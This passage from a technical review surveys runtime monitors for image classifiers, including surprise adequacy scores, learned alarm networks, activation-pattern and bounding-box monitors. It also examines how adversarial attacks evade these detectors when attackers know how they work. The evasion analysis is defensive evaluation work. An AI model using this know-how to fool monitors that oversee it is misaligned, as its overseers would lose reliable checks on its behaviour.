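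Another weakness of DSA is that it relies on single points. Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, point out that if a rare training input lies very close to a rare new one, dist_a shrinks towards zero and so does the score. In the example, adding one stray class 1 training trace at (1, 5.9) would cut the score of (1, 6) from 2 to 0.02. A single mislabelled or damaged training image could have this effect. LSA is less affected because one stray trace adds only one bump among thousands.

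Ouyang and colleagues proposed three modifications. The simplest measures dist_b from the new trace itself. This raises the score of the halfway trace at (2.5, 0) from 0.5 to 1. Without the stray trace, it also lowers the score of (1, 6) from 2 to 0.89, so the borderline input now ranks above the distant one. This is better for finding inputs near the boundary between classes, which was their aim, but worse for finding inputs unlike anything in training. The second modification replaces the nearest traces with the centres of the two classes, which gives (1, 6) a score of 0.60 with the stray trace included. The third replaces each nearest trace with the average of a small neighbourhood around it, as a compromise between a single point and a whole class.

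Papers also define DSA differently, so two papers that report "DSA" may be using different scores. Kim and Yoo's *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, for example, describes the second distance as starting from the new input, as in the first of these modifications.

DSA only works for classifiers. A network that outputs a steering angle has no classes, so there is no dist_b to compute. For such networks, Kim and colleagues used LSA, which compares each new trace with the whole training set. They didn't use dist_a alone because a new trace can be some distance from its nearest neighbour and still lie in a well-populated region.

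### The Mahalanobis and per-class variants

Computing either of the original scores for an input requires the stored traces, which becomes impractical with large training sets. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, encountered this problem at Hyundai with a network that labels every pixel of a road scene as lane, vehicle and so on. Each pixel has its own trace, so an image of 512 by 336 pixels produces 172,032 traces, and the first training set of 16,549 images would produce about 2.8 billion.

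Their solution, Mahalanobis-distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA), replaces the stored traces of a class with a summary:

MDSA(x) = √[(a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)]

Here μ is the average trace of the class, and S is its covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. (The formula in the 2023 paper omits the inverse, although its estimate of the running time includes computing one.)

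With one neuron, the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations between the new activation and the average. With several, it also accounts for which combinations of activations are normal. Suppose two neurons each have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A trace of (6, 6) has an MDSA of 1.03, while (6, 4) has an MDSA of 4.47. Each activation in both traces is only one standard deviation from its average, so a check on the range of each neuron would pass both. The second trace has a high MDSA because one activation is above its average and the other is below.

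Unlike LSA and DSA, MDSA assumes that the traces of a class have a particular shape. The average and covariance matrix it uses fully describe a class only if the traces form a single oval cloud, densest in the middle. Suppose half of a neuron's stored activations lie close to 0 and the other half close to 10. The average is 5, so a new activation of 5 gets an MDSA of 0, the lowest possible score, even though no training input produced an activation near 5.

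Such gaps are certain to occur if the summary covers several well-separated classes at once, which is the main reason for computing the score per class. Weiss and Tonella call the resulting scores PC-LSA and PC-MDSA. For an input that the network assigns to class *c*, PC-LSA is

f_c(x) = (1/*n_c*) × (sum of K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) over the *n_c* training inputs assigned to class *c*)

PC-LSA(x) = −log f_c(x)

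PC-MDSA uses the MDSA formula with the average and covariance matrix of class *c* alone. Kim and colleagues have used the per-class form of LSA for classifiers from the start, and in 2023 they made it the default for MDSA too. The definition of DSA already uses the predicted class.

The per-class form assumes that inputs with the same predicted class have similar traces. Kim and Yoo found that this can fail in networks that process language. When they plotted the traces of a network that labels words as names of people, places and so on, words with the same label fell into several separate groups, so a word in the middle of one group could be far from the centre of its class. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, each class formed a single cluster.

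They therefore clustered the traces and measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. They also made a version of LSA that models the data as a weighted sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. These versions ranked inputs better on the word-labelling task, but the versions that treat all the traces as one cluster were good enough for classifying whole texts.

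Working per class also requires enough data in every class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes. In 2023, Kim and colleagues kept a random tenth of these images, which left only about 50 traces per class, too few to determine a full covariance matrix for a layer of 64 neurons. LSA failed completely, and MDSA's ranking of test images correlated at only 0.64 with its ranking from the full training set. With 30% of the data, the correlation was 0.96.

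Scoring needs less data if each class has its own average but all classes share a single covariance matrix. A well-known OOD detector from 2018 uses this approach, which assumes that the clouds of all classes are oval and have the same size, shape and orientation. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the length of a trace, meaning its distance from zero, doesn't vary in the way these assumptions imply, and that this makes the detector less accurate. It proposes rescaling the traces before measuring distances.

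The different forms of surprise adequacy sometimes rank inputs differently. In the 2023 study, the rank correlation between LSA and MDSA was between 0.67 and 0.94 on six networks. Such correlation is expected when a layer has many neurons, because the wide kernels that Scott's rule produces make LSA behave more as if the activations formed a single cloud. DSA correlated fairly well with both on three of the four classifiers. But on the CIFAR-10 network, its correlation was only 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA, so an input near the top of DSA's ranking could be almost anywhere in the other two. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it takes the least computation, but on that network the choice of measure largely determines which inputs a detector would flag.

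### Surprise coverage

To compute surprise coverage for a whole test set, Kim and colleagues divide the scores from 0 to an upper bound *U* into *n* equal buckets:

SC = (number of buckets containing the score of some input in the set) / *n*

Bucket *i* covers scores above *U*(*i* − 1)/*n* and up to *Ui*/*n*. The 2023 paper replaces the lower bound of 0 with an adjustable one because LSA can be negative.

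The four DSA scores in the example are 0.03, 0.33, 0.5 and 2. With *U* = 2 and four buckets, the three low scores fall in the first bucket and the 2 falls in the last, so surprise coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Any one of these inputs alone would give 25% coverage, whether its score is 0.03 or 2. Surprise coverage, like the neuron counts, therefore describes a set of inputs, so a detector has to use the score itself.

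Coverage also depends on the upper bound, *U*, which testers set by hand. If *U* were 8 in the example, all four scores would fall in the first bucket and coverage would drop to 25%. In 2018, Kim and colleagues used an upper bound for LSA of 2,000 on handwritten digits and 100 on CIFAR-10. They warn in the notes to their published code that coverage may vary with this setting.

In the accumulation experiment on CIFAR-10, neuron coverage barely changed, while surprise coverage rose from 46% to 63% with LSA and from 66% to 84% with DSA. Surprise coverage therefore responds more to variety in the inputs than neuron coverage does, but its upper bound, *U*, excludes the most extreme inputs. With *U* = 2, an input with a DSA of 50 adds nothing to the count. Excluding such inputs makes sense for testers who consider them irrelevant, but they are the ones a run-time monitor most needs to flag.

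## Tests against adversarial attacks

Researchers usually test an activation-based detector by running standard attacks on a classifier and checking whether the detector can tell the altered images from ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues tested surprise adequacy this way in 2018, using the five attacks from their coverage experiment. They applied each attack to the 10,000 test images in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each attack, they trained a logistic regression on the surprise scores of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, then measured its AUROC on the remaining 9,000 of each.

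Each logistic regression was therefore tested only on the attack it was trained on. This inflates the results only to a limited extent, because AUROC depends only on how the images rank, and a logistic regression with a single score as input can only keep or reverse that ranking. The training examples matter more for choosing a threshold, which does not affect AUROC.

The attacks targeted only the classifier, so they were not designed to avoid detection. An image counted as "normal" if nobody had altered it, even if the network misclassified it. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 18% of the normal test images, and flagging one of those counted as a false alarm.

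The table shows the AUROC of DSA, the distance-based score, computed over all the neurons in each network. BIM-A and BIM-B are the two variants of the basic iterative method.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 98.34% | 76.81% |
| BIM-A | 99.38% | 72.93% |
| BIM-B | 96.97% | 71.66% |
| JSMA | 97.10% | 88.96% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.04% | 92.84% |

DSA separated adversarial digits from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but it did much worse on CIFAR-10. In 28% of random pairs of one ordinary image and one BIM-B image, it gave the ordinary image the higher surprise score.

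On CIFAR-10, BIM-B was the hardest attack for DSA to detect, even though it caused nearly all of the rise in strong activation coverage. Carlini-Wagner images were the easiest to detect, although they barely changed coverage. This may be because DSA divides by the distance between classes. If BIM-B pushes an image deep into the wrong class, the nearest training trace is probably an extreme member of that class, far from the other classes. Dividing by that large distance would keep the score low.

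### How the results depend on the layer

Kim and colleagues repeated the test on one layer at a time, which also let them include LSA, the likelihood-based score. The CIFAR-10 network has eleven layers that they could read. The table gives the AUROC of LSA for six of them, from the input side to the last hidden layer, and includes the best result for every attack. (A pooling layer condenses the output of the layer before it by summarising neighbouring positions.)

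| Attack | Activation 1 | Pooling 1 | Activation 4 | Pooling 3 | Activation 7 | Activation 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 72.91% | 93.31% | 83.31% | 63.46% | 67.96% | 59.28% |
| BIM-A | 61.59% | 61.79% | 62.73% | 51.86% | 61.09% | 52.66% |
| BIM-B | 63.30% | 78.89% | 86.15% | 99.77% | 92.18% | 99.60% |
| JSMA | 76.85% | 82.64% | 80.86% | 67.62% | 83.02% | 73.26% |
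| Carlini-Wagner | 74.01% | 73.48% | 80.42% | 56.21% | 76.85% | 62.15% |

For BIM-B, the AUROC ranges from 63.30% in the first layer to 99.77% in a layer near the end. Detection of the fast gradient sign method follows almost the opposite pattern, with the best result in an early layer and the worst in the last. This may be because the attack shifts every pixel by the same amount, which leaves a fine-grained pattern that early layers pick up and later layers smooth away. On BIM-A, LSA's AUROC does not exceed 62.73% in any layer.

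DSA improved more consistently with depth. Its best results on BIM-B (90.47%), JSMA (90.46%) and Carlini-Wagner (94.53%) came from the last hidden layer. But on the fast gradient sign method, DSA peaked at 83.25% in a middle layer and fell to 70.35% in the last. Kim and colleagues conclude that single layers work much better than all the neurons together. This holds for four of the attacks if one picks the best layer for each, but on BIM-A the best single layer reached 71.44%, slightly below the 72.93% for all neurons.

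Picking the right layer requires knowing the attack. Tuning LSA on BIM-B would lead to the third pooling layer, where its AUROC is nearly 100%. On that same layer, LSA's AUROC is 52% for BIM-A and 56% for Carlini-Wagner, which is little better than guessing. The ordinary training data can't guide the choice, because it contains no attacks.

LSA's AUROC averages 84% across the five attacks when the best layer is used for each. The best single layer, activation 4, averages 79%, but even picking that layer requires seeing the results first. Monitoring several layers at once would avoid the choice but add false alarms. If five layers each independently flagged 5% of ordinary images, together they would flag 23%.

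### A result below chance

On the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, LSA had an AUROC of 37.96% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, worse than chance. Kim and colleagues explain that the adversarial digits had lower surprise scores than the ordinary ones. DSA scored 99.10% on the same layer, so the activations did contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

Flagging *low* scores instead would raise LSA's result on this attack to 62%, but it would lower its result on the fast gradient sign method in the same layer from 93% to 7%. So whether a high or low score suggests an adversarial input can depend on the attack as well as the layer.

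The result is also fragile. In their 2023 study, Kim and colleagues varied the cut-off for dropping neurons that barely change over the training data. Against Carlini-Wagner, LSA on this layer scored 68.88% with all 128 neurons, 33.64% with 120 and 64.45% with 111. Removing eight nearly constant neurons therefore made a weak detector worse than chance. Reversing the ranking would turn 33.64% into 66.36%, close to the other two scores, so the images may have been about equally separable each time, with the logistic regression learning to flag high scores in some cases and low scores in others.

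### More datasets, and no single best layer

In the 2023 study, Kim and colleagues also extended the attacks to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and to CIFAR-100, and added MDSA, the score based on Mahalanobis distance. They trained each logistic regression on only 1% of the images and tested it on the other 99%. They used ImageNet only to check whether the network misclassified surprising images more often, which it did, and whether they could compute the scores for over a million training images.

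The next table shows the AUROC of MDSA on the layer that Kim and colleagues chose for each network. They did not run JSMA on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 83.05% | 81.63% | 93.64% | 95.39% | 86.24% |
| SVHN | 91.53% | 80.59% | 99.94% | 92.89% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.28% | 54.47% | 99.30% | 63.26% | 48.91% |
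| CIFAR-100 | 68.49% | 53.04% | 62.40% | – | 88.16% |

An attack that is easy to detect on one network can be hard to detect on another. Detection scores for BIM-B fell from over 99% on CIFAR-10 to 62% on CIFAR-100, while those for Carlini-Wagner rose from chance level to 88%. LSA showed the same reversal on these layers. Part of the difficulty on CIFAR-100 may be that the "normal" images included ones the network misclassified. It classified only about half of the ordinary test images correctly, and its errors may have looked surprising too.

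Feinman and colleagues assumed that the last hidden layer is the best for detection. The 2023 study tested this on 57 combinations of network, attack and score, and the deepest layer was best in only 17. Of the 736 AUROCs that Kim and colleagues computed across all layers, 11 were 100% and 15 were below 50%.

### Training a second network on the activations

Surprise adequacy uses a fixed formula to reduce each trace to one number. Dense-Layer Analysis, introduced in *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019), instead trains a second network on the activations to learn which differences matter. In a dense layer, every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer. The method joins the activations of all dense layers into one list and passes it to the second network, called the "alarm" network, which classifies the input as ordinary or adversarial.

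Sperl and colleagues trained a separate alarm network for each of five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, Carlini-Wagner, projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool. PGD is a refinement of the basic iterative method, and DeepFool pushes an image towards the nearest boundary between classes. They made the adversarial test examples from images that the alarm networks had not seen.

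The tests use F1 scores rather than AUROC. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of adversarial images that the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1. With equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, flagging everything scores 0.67, so a middling F1 can make a detector look better than it is.

On MNIST, every alarm network scored at least 0.97 on the attack it had trained on. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the scores were 0.82 to 0.86 for four of the attacks. The score for Carlini-Wagner was 0.73, not much better than flagging every image would score. The CIFAR-10 alarms missed 16% of adversarial images on average and wrongly flagged 22% of ordinary ones.

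Sperl and colleagues also tested each alarm network on the attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, the four networks trained on attacks other than Carlini-Wagner scored 0.82 to 0.86 on each other's attacks, but only 0.41 to 0.47 on Carlini-Wagner. The higher scores are weak evidence that the method can handle new attacks, because those four attacks are similar. Both the basic iterative method and PGD, for instance, essentially repeat the fast gradient sign step.

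Training on Carlini-Wagner worked better on MNIST, where those alarm networks scored at least 0.93 on the four other attacks, but on CIFAR-10 they scored between 0.63 and 0.72. Even when trained on all the attacks at once, the two CIFAR-10 networks scored only 0.74 and 0.69 on Carlini-Wagner. These results give little reason to rely on Sperl and colleagues' claim that their method will most likely detect future attacks.

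Sperl and colleagues also added noise to ordinary images, distorting them as much as the attacks did. If the alarm networks responded to any distortion, they should have failed badly on these images, but their F1 scores fell by at most 10%. The researchers then tried to train an alarm network to recognise ordinary images that the classifier got wrong, but the network could not learn to do so. The activations therefore seem to have contained signs of an attack rather than of an error.

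The method also worked outside image classification. Sperl and colleagues tested it on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced words in the reviews with similar ones until the network's output changed, and the alarm network detected the altered reviews with an F1 score of 0.96. For recordings altered to mislead a speech-to-text system, the F1 score was 0.82. Each test used only one attack, so the results don't show whether the alarm network would also detect a different attack on text or speech.

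### Recent detectors and the size of the changes

Research since 2025 has produced higher scores, though often on easier tests. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) records the connections between neurons as well as their activations. For each input, it builds a graph of the active parts of the network, linked by the weights between them. A second network, designed to process graphs, then classifies the input as ordinary or adversarial.

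On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Ben Hmida and colleagues' detector had an AUROC above 99% for each of six attacks when it had trained on the same attack. The AUROC was also above 99% when they trained the detector only on white-box attacks, which use the classifier's internal weights, and tested it on black-box attacks, which use only its outputs, and when they did the reverse. Training on one family of attacks and testing on another is a harder test than using the same family for both.

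The attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. A more common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 3%. Larger changes probably disturb the activations more, so the results may not hold for subtler attacks. The test of transfer between white-box and black-box attacks also seems to have been small. The reported detection rates differ by multiples of 3.33 percentage points, as they would with 30 images of each kind.

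*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that compares how a model processes an input with how it processes trusted examples. The CIFAR-10 test kept the settings from earlier backdoor experiments, so nobody had tuned the detector for adversarial attacks. It scored 98.2% on PGD and 97.2% on AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks. It scored only 88.0% on the fast gradient sign method, the simplest of the four attacks tested, so a simple attack isn't necessarily the easiest to detect.

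### Attackers who know the detector

None of the attacks in the tests so far were designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector could use the same adversarial images or look for others that it misses, and so can do at least as well as these attacks. The measured detection rate is therefore an upper bound on the rate against an informed attacker, and the tests don't measure how much lower that rate might be. Tests with fixed attacks can show that a detector is insecure, but not that it is secure.

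In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten published detectors and found that all of them failed against attackers who knew how they worked.

A study should state what its attacker knows. Tests with fixed attacks show how a detector performs against someone who reuses a published attack and may not know that the detector exists. A more capable attacker may know the type of detector but not its settings. The hardest test assumes that the attacker knows everything, including the detector's weights and threshold. Ben Hmida and colleagues say that they have not tested an attacker who tries to avoid their detector.

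Sperl and colleagues tested Dense-Layer Analysis against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Despite the detector, 99% of the attacks succeeded on MNIST and 84.1% on CIFAR-10. The attacker had to change the images more than without the detector, on average 62% more on MNIST and 36 times as much on CIFAR-10. A person might notice such changes, but a run-time monitor often has to work without anyone looking at the images. The CIFAR-10 result may also overstate the detector's robustness, because the attack there ran for at most 100 iterations, compared with 3,000 on MNIST.

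In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested how far the AUROC of several detectors can fall when the attacker knows which detector is used. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. Two of the detectors read activations, one using logistic regression and the other a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how neurons vary together. The paper proposes a "verifier", a second classifier trained against informed attackers. The system flags an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the first classifier's answer.

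The table shows each detector's AUROC, then the share of successful attacks it missed. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3% (98% missed) | 8% (99% missed) | 37% (100% missed) |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 1% (100% missed) | 16% (97% missed) | 12% (100% missed) |
| Verifier | 79% (57% missed) | 81% (57% missed) | 80% (51% missed) |

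An AUROC of 3% means the adversarial images nearly always scored as *more* normal than the real ones. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence failed in the same way, so the weakness is not specific to activation-based detectors.

The verifier was much better, but it still missed more than half of the attacks while flagging about 5% of ordinary images. Its detection rate also depended on the kind of change it was trained against. When the attacker was limited in the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the verifier missed 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10.

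Vashagh and Razavi-Far used activation patterns only to help create difficult training examples, and the verifier does not read activations when in use. Its advantage did not come from these patterns, since leaving them out of training raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 79% to 83%, although its accuracy on ordinary images fell. In a separate comparison, removing the training against informed attackers cut the AUROC from 82% to 1%.

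A month earlier, the same researchers had reported better results for a detector that does use activations. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) wanted to reuse a detector after replacing the classifier it protects. Without adaptation, their detector had an AUROC of 30% on a new network, because the new network's activations had different meanings. After adaptation, its AUROC averaged 88% against attackers who knew about the detector, but at its fixed threshold it labeled only 71% of images correctly.

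Even this may be optimistic. The detector's AUROC was lowest, at 84%, against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Against an attack with 100 steps, it was 91%. An informed attacker with more steps should be able to lower the AUROC at least as much, so the longer attacks may not have fully used what the attacker knew. Or many of the single-step images may have failed to fool the classifier and therefore looked ordinary.

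*Learning to Verify* counts only attacks that fooled the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that a credible evaluation requires attacking each detector directly, checking that the altered images stay within the stated limits, and reporting how often the attacks succeed. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a detector seem more secure than it is. Even a direct attack gives only an upper bound on security, because someone may later find a better one.

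There is also a theoretical reason to doubt near-perfect results against informed attackers. Tramèr proved in 2022 that a detector that withstands such attackers for changes up to a given size could be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large, though the classifier might be far too slow to use. Robust classifiers have been difficult to build, so an activation-based detector with an AUROC of 99% against an informed attacker would be a major advance if the attack was strong enough.

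## Tests on the model's own errors: monitors that store activation patterns

Even without an attack, a network can misclassify some images from the same source as its training data. A detector for these errors should flag those images and pass the ones the network gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call this "out-of-model-scope" detection in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. In their experiments, very good results on OOD inputs could give a false impression of safety and didn't show which monitor was best at finding errors.

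*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) tested a monitor on this task. The monitor checks whether the network's internal state resembles any state from training that led to the same answer. For example, if the network labels a scooter as a car but no car in the training data produced a similar state, the monitor warns that the training data do not support the answer.

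### From activations to a comfort zone

The monitor reduces each activation to a single bit. Cheng and colleagues build and use it in five steps:

1. Choose a ReLU layer near the output and run the training images through the finished network.
2. For each image that the network classifies correctly, write 1 for every neuron with an activation above zero and 0 for the rest. This string of bits is the image's activation pattern.
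3. Store the patterns of each class separately.
4. Enlarge each set by adding all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ positions.
5. For a new image, look up its pattern in the set of the predicted class, and warn if it is missing.

The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance. Cheng and colleagues call the enlarged set for class *c* its γ-comfort zone:

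Z(*c*, γ) = all patterns within Hamming distance γ of a stored pattern of class *c*

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only stored pattern is 001. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only 001. With γ = 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With γ = 2, it accepts every pattern except 110, and with γ = 3, it accepts all eight patterns and so never warns.

Real layers leave much more of the pattern space uncovered. Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. With γ = 2, each stored pattern expands to a group of 821, so even 60,000 training images that each produced a different pattern would cover less than 0.005% of the space.

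The monitor is therefore a detector whose score is the Hamming distance to the nearest stored pattern of the predicted class and whose threshold is γ.

### Looking up a pattern quickly

Cheng and colleagues store each comfort zone as a binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart. Each node stands for one neuron and has two exits, one for 0 and one for 1. In the example with γ = 1, a pattern that starts with 00 belongs to the zone whatever its third bit is. A pattern that starts with 01 or 10 belongs only if its third bit is 1, and a pattern that starts with 11 doesn't belong.

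A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, even if the set contains millions of patterns. The diagram also saves memory by merging branches that continue in the same way, such as 01 and 10 here. Enlarging the set is easy because the software only has to ignore one bit at a time. For 001, this gives –01, 0–1 and 00–, where the dash stands for either value.

The diagram can still become too large. Its size depends on the order of the neurons, and finding the best order is computationally hard. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For wider layers, they suggest monitoring only the neurons that most affect the score of the relevant class. They measure this effect by the gradient, which is how much the class score changes per small change in the neuron's activation. If the layer feeds directly into the class scores, the gradient is the weight of the connection.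 The monitor then ignores unusual activations in all the other neurons.

Olber and colleagues later avoided the limit by removing the diagram. As Cheng and colleagues explain in a 2023 tutorial, this version stores the patterns in a plain table and compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

### How many errors the monitor catches

The 2018 test used a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) that got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. The monitored layer had 40 neurons. Cheng and colleagues report what share of the images the monitor flagged and what share of the flagged images were errors. They don't report what share of all errors the monitor caught, but it follows from the other figures:

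share of errors caught = (share of images flagged) × (share of errors among them) / (error rate)

With γ = 0, this is 7.66% × 10.70% / 1.19%, or 69%. The counts in the table come from the published percentages, which match whole numbers of images in a validation set of 10,000.

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among them | Share of all 119 errors caught | Error rate among unflagged images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
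| 0 | 766 (7.66%) | 82 (10.70%) | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 201 (2.01%) | 44 (21.89%) | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 60 (0.6%) | 19 (31.66%) | 16% | 1.01% |

With γ = 0, a flagged image was nine times as likely as an average one to be misclassified, and with γ = 2 it was 27 times as likely.

But even at γ = 0, the strictest possible setting, the monitor missed 37 errors. Each of those images had exactly the same pattern as a correctly classified training image of the class that the network wrongly chose. No value of γ can catch them, so the monitor can't reach a true-positive rate of 95% and has no FPR95. As with surprise adequacy, storing more training data wouldn't help.

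Cheng and colleagues choose γ by increasing it until a warning is likely to mean an error. For MNIST, they highlight γ = 2, where the monitor gives no warning for 99.4% of images. Choosing γ this way keeps false alarms rare, but the monitor then misses 100 of the 119 errors, and the error rate among the images it accepts is only slightly lower than without a monitor. Missing this many errors may be acceptable if a warning makes a car brake. If a warning only prompts a check against a second sensor, γ = 0 would probably be the better choice.

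Cheng and colleagues didn't compare the monitor with the network's own confidence or with other predictors of errors, so their test doesn't show whether the patterns reveal errors that a simpler check would miss.

They also tested a traffic-sign classifier with an error rate of 3.27%, but built the monitor only for stop signs. The monitor read 21 of the layer's 84 neurons.

| γ | Images flagged | Errors among them |
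| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The same calculation doesn't work here because the error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign, while the monitor checks only stop signs. With γ = 0, it would imply that the monitor caught 102% of errors. The paper doesn't give the error rate for stop signs alone.

The percentages are consistent with a small test set of 240 images, of which the monitor flagged 79, 36, 17 and 11 as γ rose. The flagged images included 8, 7, 7 and 6 errors, respectively. If these counts are right, raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost two of the eight errors caught. This is a much better trade-off than on MNIST, but it is based on very few errors.

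### The "sure guarantee"

Cheng and colleagues argue that their monitor is easier to certify for safety than a statistical detector. The comfort zone contains every stored pattern, so a warning always means that the new pattern is unlike them. They call this a "sure guarantee", as opposed to one that holds only with some probability. They note that probabilities measured on a test set may not hold on the road, because real traffic will probably differ from the test data.

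The guarantee is valid but covers very little, because a warning proves only that the pattern is new, and the network's answer may still be right. On MNIST, the network was right in 89% of warnings with γ = 0 and 68% with γ = 2. The link between new patterns and wrong answers is statistical, so it has the weakness that the guarantee was supposed to avoid. Cheng and colleagues say that the error rate they measured among warnings with γ = 2, 31.66%, carries over to real use only if the data don't shift.

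If the monitor gives no warning, the network's answer can still be wrong, as it was in the 37 errors with familiar patterns. The activations can also be unusual, because the monitor counts both 0.8 and 800 as 1. With γ above 0, the pattern may never have occurred in training.

A training image that the network got wrong can also count as "new" and trigger a warning, because the monitor stores only patterns from correctly classified images. Leaving out misclassified images seems sensible, since Guérin and colleagues found that removing them from the training data led to better monitors.

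### Boxes in place of bits

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the range of each activation instead of reducing it to a bit. For each class, they find every neuron's lowest and highest activation on the correctly classified training images. These ranges form a bounding box. The monitor accepts a new input only if every activation lies within its range for the predicted class.

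In their example, a layer with two neurons produces five training traces for one class: (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39). The box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new trace of (0.03, 0.35) is inside the box, and one of (0.03, 0.45) is outside. An on-off monitor would accept both new traces, as well as (5, 9), because both neurons are active in all three, as they are in two of the training traces.

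Boxes also need less computation and memory. Checking one takes at most two comparisons per neuron, and its size in memory doesn't depend on the number of training images. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds using four layers, while the on-off monitor took 17 seconds using one. Building the on-off monitor's decision diagram for a layer of 84 neurons used up 8 GB of memory, so the limit on layer size can be far below 200 neurons.

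A box treats each neuron separately, so it also accepts combinations of in-range values that never occurred in training. To reduce this empty space within the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues divide each class's traces into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.

Tight boxes cause more false alarms, especially with little training data. Suppose *n* training images and one new image come from the same source. The new image is equally likely to rank anywhere among them in a neuron's activation, so the chance that it sets a new maximum or minimum for that neuron is at most 2/(*n* + 1). With 6,000 images per class and 40 neurons, the chance that a new image falls outside a single box is at most about 1.3%. With 900 images and 84 neurons, the limit is about 19%. In practice the risk may be somewhat higher, because the network was fitted to the training images. On traffic signs, with fewer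 than 1,000 images per class, Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

They prove that false alarms stop once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. This follows almost directly from the definition, and an engineer can't check whether the boxes have converged without seeing all future inputs. They also acknowledge that an input inside a box may not belong to the class, and suggest running another detector in parallel to catch unfamiliar inputs that fall inside.

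The experiments by Henzinger and colleagues give less information about ordinary errors than the 2018 MNIST test did. They trained each network on only some of the classes in a dataset and then tested it on all of them. Every image of an unknown class counts as an error, because the network cannot classify it correctly. The reported detections therefore include both images of unknown classes and ordinary mistakes. On MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms, but they found this value from the test results.

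Monitoring more layers also helped. The monitor accepted an image only if its activations were inside the boxes at every layer, and adding layers produced mostly correct warnings. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons too, which limit pairs of activations as well as single ones. Octagons on one layer detected less and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers, and took 121 seconds instead of 2.

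All these monitors output only yes or no, but Yahiaoui and colleagues later turned the box test into a graded score for OOD detection.

### Boxes for wrong decisions

The boxes of Henzinger and colleagues use only correct decisions. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also draw boxes around the traces of training images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

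- accept, if the trace lies only in a box of correct decisions
- uncertain, if it lies in boxes of both kinds
- reject, if it lies in no box of correct decisions.

In their example, four training images correctly assigned to class 1 have the traces (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). Two images wrongly assigned to it have the traces (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). The table compares the verdicts when one box encloses all four correct traces and when each nearby pair has its own box.

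| New trace | One box | Two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.14, 0.13) | accept | accept |
| (0.3, 0.3) | uncertain | reject |
| (0.58, 0.56) | accept | reject |

With one box, the wrong decisions lie entirely inside the range of the correct ones. Splitting the box separates them and also excludes the empty space around (0.58, 0.56).

The record of wrong decisions can only change an "accept" into an "uncertain", because the monitor already rejects any trace outside the correct boxes. Many uncertain verdicts mean that the boxes are too coarse or that the network doesn't separate its right and wrong answers well.

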